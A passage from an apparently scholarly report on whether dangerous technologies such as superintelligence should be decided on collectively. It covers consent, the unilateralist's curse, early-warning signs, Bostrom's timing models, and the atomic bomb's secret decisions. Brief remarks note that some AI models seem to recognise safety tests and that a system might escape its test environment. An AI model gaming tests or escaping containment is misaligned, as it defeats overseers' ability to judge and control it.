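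One argument against a collective decision is that the public has already consented by using AI products. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. But consent requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to, and many people use a product because they fear falling behind at work or because everyone else uses it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter has also not agreed to let its maker build a superintelligence. Even if a product had a billion users, the other seven billion people would face the same danger without having consented.

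For an ordinary product, it is hard to say who counts as affected. Cooper distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect ones, who are affected by other people's use. When school students use ChatGPT, for instance, their teachers are affected whether or not they use it themselves. Someone would have to decide where this second group ends. That decision is easy for a black ball because the group includes everyone alive.

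The people affected by the decision also include those not yet born, whom nobody can consult. Whether they will ever exist may depend on the decision. A group could appoint trustees to speak for them, but it would have to decide how much weight to give the trustees. If each future person counted as much as a living one, the trustees could outvote everybody else, and if future people counted for nothing, the living could risk the whole human future. The consent argument provides no way to choose a weight between these extremes.

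### The unilateralist's curse

Even if consent did not matter, there would be a reason to distrust decisions that developers make alone. Suppose several developers could each publish a model that might help people make pathogens. All of them want what is best for the world, and all but one think publication is too dangerous. The one who disagrees publishes despite the others' caution. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, and each sometimes misjudges the consequences, the group will take harmful steps too often, because the most optimistic member decides.

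One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have imported them, but the country had virtually none until 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two for hunting. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N developers wrongly judges a dangerous step to be safe with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.1, that chance is 10 per cent with one developer, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

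Now suppose the five developers agree to follow a majority vote. They take the dangerous step only if at least three of them are wrong. The chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. Adding the chances of four and five errors brings the total to 0.86 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without the vote.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the developers' errors are independent. They may all rely on the same flawed test and so make the same mistake. To see the effect, suppose that in some share of cases all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that in the remaining cases they judge independently.

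| Share of cases with a common verdict | At least one of five proceeds | Majority of five approves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.9% |
| A quarter | 33% | 3% |
| Half | 25% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because five developers who always agree are no more likely to go ahead than one. But correlated errors also make voting less useful. If the developers share a verdict in half of all cases, voting still reduces the danger to about a fifth of what it would be without a vote. If they always agree, voting achieves nothing. AI developers probably share many errors, since they train similar models in similar ways. If those models can recognize safety tests, as some of Anthropic's seem to, every company that relies on such tests could be misled at the same time.

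A vote can be worse than leaving the choice to one person. If each developer is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68 per cent of the time. That is still better than letting any of them go ahead alone, which would lead to the dangerous step in 99 per cent of cases.

Voting is one of several ways to counter the curse. Bostrom and colleagues show that people who cannot communicate can compensate by being more cautious. In their example, the true value of a step and the errors in judging it both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If four people can act, each should go ahead only if they judge the step to be worth at least 1, rather than anything above zero. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because only that person's errors would matter. In the example of the five developers, this rule would cut the danger from 41 to 10 per cent.

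The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block a beneficial step. If each of five people wrongly opposes the step with probability 0.1, it will be blocked 41 per cent of the time. Giving everyone a veto in response to the curse therefore replaces too much action with too little. A majority rule protects against both errors.

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. A vote among those able to take the step may be biased, since it leaves out people who never prepared for the step because they thought it was a bad idea. In AI, for example, a scientist who considers superintelligence too dangerous is unlikely to start a company to build it. Opening the vote to everyone affected would correct the bias, and the consent argument also supports doing so.

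Another objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and admit that their principle might not have done more good than harm in the past. But they suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against the principle.

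The objection is strong when people can survive their mistakes. They can learn from a harmful leak or a failed experiment, so a society can accept many such failures for the sake of a few great successes. A black ball leaves no such chance to learn, and because humanity has never drawn one, we can't judge from history how well lone actors would handle it.

### What outsiders know

The argument from knowledge holds that a diverse group may assess a technology better than a few experts who think alike. It assumes that people with different training and experience make different mistakes, and that combining their judgements can cancel many of these out. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, uses this idea to defend democracy in general in her book *Democratic Reason*, and Cremer and Whittlestone apply it to AI in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Cremer and Luke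 Kemp, criticizes the study of existential risk for relying on an unrepresentative moral outlook.

Averaging several people's estimates can cancel out their errors. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10 per cent, and three people estimate it at 2, 8 and 20 per cent. Each of them is wrong, but their average is exactly 10 per cent. If three close colleagues estimate it at 2, 3 and 4 per cent, they agree much more, but their average of 3 per cent is far too low.

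Independence can make up for a lack of expertise. The table above describes five experts who share a verdict in half of all cases, and their majority was wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Five citizens who each err twice as often as an individual expert, but independently, would do almost as well. Their majority would be wrong 6 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine such citizens only 2 per cent.

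However, majority voting reduces error only if people are right more often than not. In an assembly of 101 people who are each wrong 45 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in about 16 per cent of cases, but this rises to about 84 per cent if each person is wrong 55 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if people err independently, and citizens' errors aren't fully independent, since they may all have seen the same film or heard the same expert.

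Public ignorance is a serious objection to deciding together before building. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites several studies in which people without technical training poorly understood how AI works and relied on metaphors and cues from prominent figures. Few citizens could judge whether a safety test for a biological model is sound.

But Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, also argue that much of the disagreement among experts about the future of AI comes from different views of history and of how technology changes, rather than from technical questions. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, which deserves no more weight in an expert than in anyone else. He put his own fears down to being "mildly depressed".

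The objection is therefore strongest against letting citizens decide technical matters. Experts are better at estimating how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit, has no technical answer. These questions are hard to separate in practice, because whoever estimates the risk can strongly influence what people accept. Cremer and Whittlestone believe that ordinary people quickly learn enough to contribute, and they point to Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as a success. They concede that such exercises are hard to evaluate, because studies judge them against different goals.

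How much outsiders can add depends on the danger. They can help guard against harm that builds up from many small causes. A teacher, for example, may notice that pupils have stopped thinking for themselves, which engineers are unlikely to look for. But teachers can contribute little to judging whether a model could help someone build a virus.

### Too early or too late

The fourth argument concerns timing. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change because companies, jobs and institutions depend on it. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on the first half, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". If a technology could cause irreversible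 disaster, the later stage may never come. If that is right, people have to decide early, even though they know little.

Fifteen scholars, many of them philosophers, made an early call for such a decision in *Acknowledging AI's dark side*, a letter to the journal *Science* (Didier, Duan and colleagues, 2015). They asked for AI development to slow down until more people could take part in decisions about it. This was seven years before ChatGPT, when a slowdown would have disrupted far fewer products and users, but there was also far less evidence that one was necessary.

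The usual alternative is to release a technology and deal with the harm afterwards, through lawsuits and new rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* objects that AI's risks are too large and uncertain for decades of litigation. Courts can't compensate victims after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors or functioning legal system. Waiting can also be a mistake with smaller harms. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) explains that harm in a complex system can spread so fast that an early intervention based on limited information would work, but a later, better-informed one would not.

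The dilemma is also a reason to hesitate, because a group that decides early may ban something harmless, or delay a technology that would have protected people, as Tabarrok feared. Deliberation is also slow, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) considers traditional deliberative processes ill-equipped for the speed and complexity of AI. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insoluble, and favoured arrangements that people can adjust as evidence comes in. That advice is better suited to a rule that people can tighten or relax than to the release of an open-weight model, which nobody can undo.

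### Early-warning signs

One way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance on signs that a dangerous ability is approaching, and to hold the public debate when one of them appears. Cremer and Whittlestone call such signs "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts from different fields list the milestones on the way to some important event, such as AI that can manipulate voters.
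2. They draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those it would make possible.
3. They pick out the milestones from which many arrows lead, or which block the only path to something important.

When AI reaches one of these milestones, researchers alert the public, and citizens likely to be affected meet with experts to discuss what to do. This lets people deliberate about a specific development before its effects arrive, so they rely less on vague forecasts or hindsight.

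To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts had named the main obstacles to AI with the abilities of an average adult. They turned these obstacles into milestones and drew the arrows between them themselves. They identified flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and update it later, as a candidate warning sign because they expected it to enable several other abilities. They stress that a real map would need many more contributors, and that a wrong map could direct attention to the wrong danger. They would still rather have some false alarms than miss a real warning. A good map could also speed developers up by showing them what to work on next.

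The day an AI system acquired flexible memory would be difficult to identify. A workable sign needs a test and a result fixed in advance. For biological weapons, the sign might be that AI doubles a beginner's odds of success in a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. But the trial would have to be much larger than theirs to detect a doubling reliably.

The thresholds in developers' safety policies already resemble early-warning signs, but the companies themselves write them, judge whether they have been crossed, and sometimes reword them. A warning also helps only if it comes early enough to act on. If open-weight models follow the best closed ones by four to seven months, as they have in cybersecurity, a warning when the closed model appears leaves less than seven months to organize a debate, reach a decision and enforce it. Citizens would probably have to agree beforehand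 on what each sign should trigger.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom, who proposed the black ball, also makes the most developed case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, in which a player who declines the game stays safe. About 62 million people die every year, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing. He argues that each year of delay means more of these deaths, so even a dangerous technology may be worth having soon.

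His simplest model covers only the choice of whether to build superintelligence. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without it. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone at once. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. That limit depends on the size of the life extension, and would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

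The next model asks when to launch. Waiting allows researchers to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. If the initial risk is p₀, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It produces these delays:

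| Initial risk of killing everyone | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The delays are short because, in the model, it is best to launch while the risk is still high. When safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, because waiting another year would lose more expected life than it saved. When safety improves by 50 per cent a year, the risk at launch is 3.4 per cent. Many people would refuse a gamble with an 18.6 per cent chance of killing everyone, even if it raised average life expectancy.

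Bostrom accepts part of this criticism. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and that allowing for such caution makes the best delays somewhat longer. He also says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. His largest omission is that he deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, although extinction would also prevent all later generations. He points out that his 2003 work showed that if those generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

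In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects even from the standpoint of someone alive today, because he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

The comparison with surgery also supports deciding together before building. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. The patient decides, after hearing the risks. If humanity is the patient, people should hear Bostrom's calculation before they choose, but it does not entitle any developer to choose for them.

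Bostrom's more detailed models support moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers can then examine the real system. This assumes they can study it safely before release, which is doubtful if it might escape from its test environment.

He also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy that responds to safety tests. In his example, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and a system with risk r fails a test with probability r. Leaving aside any safety work between tests, passing once lowers the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent, and passing twice lowers it to about 12. The Collingridge dilemma and the cost of delay therefore need not support opposite policies, since people could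 agree early on the conditions for release and then pause late, only if a system fails to meet them.

### Unfair majorities

Even a well-informed majority may treat a minority unfairly. The old and the sick have less time to wait for a cure, and the poor may have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble. Bostrom argues that, from self-interest alone, these groups should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. If the healthy outnumber the sick, a simple vote could postpone treatments that the sick urgently need. A majority could also accept a risk of death on behalf of people who refused it.

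Bostrom suggests that a temporary pause could also become permanent if the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may have its own reasons to postpone it. This could happen with an assembly whose membership changes regularly, though a fixed end date for the pause would make it less likely.

Democracies usually protect minorities through rights, courts and supermajority requirements. These protections make decisions easier to block, which brings back the risk of rejecting something beneficial. But leaving the choice to developers does not solve the problem, because they are a much smaller minority with their own interests, including profit and fame.

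### Less careful rivals

A group can also decide well and still make the world more dangerous if others ignore its decision. If one country's citizens vote for a pause, developers elsewhere can continue, and those who continue may be the least careful. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire, including secret programmes, an exemption that moves the work into the military, and an enforcement system that leads towards totalitarian rule. Critics feared that his earlier surveillance proposal could also lead to totalitarian rule.

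How much this matters depends on the chance of being overtaken. Suppose that a careful developer's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a rival's has a 15 per cent chance, and only the first system launched matters. A pause would halve the careful developer's risk to 2.5 per cent, but the rival would launch first with probability q. The overall risk with a pause is 2.5 + 12.5q per cent, which is below 5 per cent only if q is less than 20 per cent.

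The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause by one company or country, and weaker against a pause shorter than the developer's lead. Bostrom finds the shorter pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading American companies are only months apart, so the pause would have to be brief. A longer pause would require the main competitors to stop together. Bostrom thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

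### Is superintelligence inevitable?

The last objection is that collective decisions are pointless because someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides. Fisher and Severini trace this belief to a long line of predictions about accelerating progress. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a general "Law of Acceleration" and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

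Later versions relied on computer chips. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but expects one that improves faster to follow it, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added that superintelligence would give its owners such an advantage that people would do anything to build it first.

A growth curve records what people chose to do, so it cannot show that they have no choice. Transistor counts on chips rose for decades because companies kept investing in smaller transistors. Rapid progress in AI since Fisher and Severini wrote makes superintelligence look more feasible, but likewise does not show that nobody could stop it. Bostrom's forecasts are more careful than Vinge's or Kurzweil's, since they depend on superintelligence being technically possible and on development continuing, which a collective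 decision could change.

The belief may also be partly self-fulfilling. If every developer expects the others to go ahead, each has a reason to hurry, and their haste confirms the expectation. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which people cooperate only if they trust others to do the same.

Restraint has some precedents. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although cloning other mammals has been possible since the 1990s. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, despite a broad consensus against doing so. Society can tolerate a few such violations, but a single violation of a ban on a black ball technology might be catastrophic. A model file is also much easier to copy and hide than a nuclear weapon in orbit. These cases suggest that people can sometimes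 restrain a technology, but they give little assurance that a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would hold.

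## The atomic bomb: a decision taken in secret

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of people building a technology that some of them thought might endanger everyone. Between 1939 and 1946, physicists, officials and politicians had to decide whether to publish the science, whether to risk a first test, whether to continue after Germany's defeat, how to use the weapon, and whether to hand it over to an international authority. The public knew nothing about the project until August 1945. The case is an imperfect guide to AI because, as Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the bomb was a weapon developed while the great powers were at war or close to it, whereas newer technologies are not weapons in themselves and may come from companies.

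### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Bostrom's "easy nukes" story begins with real events. After Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

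In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

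By mid-March, the Columbia group had found about two neutrons per fission, just enough to make a chain reaction possible. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. Deferring to the majority in this way is one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse.

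However, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had no part in that vote, and it had just published the news that fission releases neutrons. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart describes the plan that Szilard's friends cabled to Paris at the end of March. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan.

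Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed the credit for his discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. As far as he knew, the pact came from two little-known refugees, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy, and an inaccurate American press release had convinced the French that the secret was already out. George Pegram, the senior physicist Fermi and Szilard had asked to settle their dispute, then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published too.

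On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. A few physicists had made the decision to publish without any government taking part, and a single laboratory could defeat the plan to withhold such results.

A second attempt succeeded a year later. In April 1940 an American government committee left censorship to the scientists. That June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which soon controlled all American publication on the subject. At Pegram's request, Fermi had already withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists mismeasured carbon's absorption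 and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements and the Germans don't seem to have noticed.

### The state takes over

In 1941 President Roosevelt gave control of atomic policy to a small group of senior officials. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told the scientists to help make the bomb and not to discuss or suggest policy. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about one American in a thousand, but most did not know what they were making. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President in April 1945.

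The Soviet government knew much more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave it detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The secrecy therefore kept the project from American voters and most of their representatives, but not from the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival.

Ord thinks excluding the scientists from policy was a large mistake, because they had thought harder than the politicians about what the bomb would do to the world. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. By Ord's account, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, rejected the plan. Roosevelt's support is doubtful, since that September he and Churchill signed a memorandum that rejected the idea and called for inquiries into Bohr. Nobody knows whether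 Bohr's plan would have prevented the Cold War.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, also in the group, calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely", as he told the science writer Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

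The best-known version of the argument is a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog cautions that their reasoning before the test may have been slightly different. The report compares two rates. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses energy when its electrons give off radiation that escapes. The ratio between them is the safety factor:

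S = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

The reaction can sustain itself only if S is below 1. Where measurements were missing, the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide. Even so, S stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the air grew hotter. The abstract, reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, gives a minimum of about 1.6. Heating the air enough to reach that minimum would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then planning. In a large volume of hot air, further energy losses would also have raised S again.

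Yet the report ends by mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls for more research. Two physicists settled the matter in 1979 by showing that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, even if they contained 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do.

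The scientists were right, but they disagreed about how certain they could have been in 1945. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the safety calculations for the test relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He may have exaggerated the test's risk to make the hydrogen bomb, which he wanted to build, look safe.

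### Three in a million?

Many accounts say that Compton set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Buck reported that Compton would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

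Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* expresses doubt that any meaningful calculation could have produced one. The documents show that physicists took the danger seriously and checked it, but not that anyone set a limit in advance and then demonstrated that the risk was below it.

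If Compton did accept a risk of three in a million, that meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, almost none of whom had heard of the bomb. The President may not have known about the danger either. According to a reader's comment on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Daniel Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that he found no evidence that the scientists ever told the civilian authorities. By contrast, Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, later claimed that he and Hitler had discussed whether a chain reaction might consume the Earth.

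The first test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. As *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains, there was pressure not to postpone it, because Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether he had a working bomb. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

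### When the experts were wrong

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had wrongly assumed that only one of them would contribute much energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the time, says the accident gave the public its first real look at the hydrogen bomb programme.

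The Bravo explosion was almost twice the designers' upper limit, a larger error than the margin of 1.6 in the ignition report. The comparison is not exact, because the Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield correctly, while Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger. Bravo is better evidence that experts can leave out something important, and a safety margin gives little protection against a reaction that nobody has thought of.

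Even an unlikely flaw in a safety argument matters when the risk at issue is very small. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The risk from flaws alone is then 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Doing the same kind of safety calculation more precisely would not reduce this risk. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against the test and another to repeat the analysis independently. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review.

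In 1946, before a planned underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar objection from outside the field. He found the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" very weak. He was less afraid of the explosion than of a public backlash against science if people learned that their safety had depended on flimsy evidence.

### The race continues without a rival

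Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German leadership had decided against a large programme in 1942, and by the end of 1944 American investigators in Europe had found strong evidence that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos that December. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

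By then the United States had other reasons to finish the bomb. It was still fighting Japan, and many estimates put the deaths from an invasion far above those from an atomic attack. Ord adds that less noble motives included ending the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share of control over Japan, and impressing the Soviets before the negotiations over Europe. James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

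Ord still thinks the race against Germany was reasonable, given what people knew at the time. Einstein, who had signed the letter that first alerted Roosevelt, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Both views are compatible with the narrower criticism that no one had to justify the project again after it began. The Interim Committee, which the Secretary of War set up in May 1945, discussed how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war, but not whether to finish the bomb.

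### The Franck Report and the petition

On 1 June, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, signed a report against a surprise attack. They argued that America could not keep its monopoly for long, and that such an attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the weapon. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations. They thought even a demonstration might be unwise if the prospects for international control were poor, because it would start the arms race sooner.

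The committee asked its four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, whether a demonstration could end the war. They reluctantly concluded that it could not, and added that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions.

Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, which he and 69 others signed. It asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full surrender terms and still refused, and to consider the danger of an arms race. It was dated 17 July, the day after Trinity, but Truman never received it. Ord says Byrnes blocked it, while the Nuclear Museum says General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, and his colleagues did all they could to keep it from the President. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer, who was himself one of the four scientists advising on the bomb's use, persuaded Teller not to support the petition, arguing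 that scientists should not meddle in politics.

Neither document was likely to succeed, because the signatories had no formal role in the decision and could not appeal to Congress or the newspapers without revealing the secret. The government had needed scientists to learn that a bomb was possible, but by the summer of 1945 the army had the bomb and no longer needed the agreement of those who had doubts.

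A public decision might not have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a Gallup poll taken in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings. But they answered after the event, in wartime, without having heard the Chicago scientists' arguments. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs, the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria, or both led Japan to surrender.

### The plans for international control

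Public debate began only after the war. In March 1946, a group led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, published a plan for an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and own and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still run less dangerous facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence.

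The group did not think inspection alone would work. If countries ran the plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each country was secretly preparing to make weapons. But if the Authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a clear violation. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

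Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments for violations, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls later. It also insisted on keeping its veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to admit inspectors and stop their own programme while America still had bombs. America's allies would probably have held a majority in the authority overseeing this. The Soviet plan would have required America to give up its only atomic advantage without a reliable way to detect cheating. In December, the United Nations Atomic Energy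 Commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Some historians blame Baruch's terms for the plan's failure. Others think Stalin, who had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, would have rejected any plan that involved foreign inspectors. Both may be right, since even the milder Acheson-Lilienthal plan required inspection and left America with its bombs during the transition. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the period from 1944 to 1951, also question how sincere the plan's supporters were. They conclude, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that radical schemes for controlling such technologies can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also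 describe the public as an important source of pressure for cooperation, though poorly informed and easy to manipulate.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Scientists later regained some of their influence. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes how a group of technical and social scientists campaigned against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The group agreed on a few concrete goals and built links with both policymakers and Soviet scientists, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By then the two countries had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

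## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: research halted for debate

In July 1974, a committee of American biologists published an appeal in *Science* and *Nature* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain genetic experiments until the dangers were better understood. Time's *Doomsday* compares this with the attempt by Szilard and his friends to keep fission research secret in 1939, which failed when one laboratory refused to join. The biologists didn't need secrecy, and because they asked colleagues to delay experiments rather than papers, nobody lost credit for a discovery already made. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

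Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They might put an animal gene into a small carrier, such as a virus or a ring of bacterial DNA, which takes it into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the gene as it multiplies. Researchers can use this method to study single genes and to make medicines in bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species that also lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes for cancer, a toxin or antibiotic resistance might escape and infect people.

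Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, chaired the committee, which belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. The committee's moratorium covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, while other work continued. The committee also called for an international meeting to discuss how to deal with the hazards.

### The Asilomar conference

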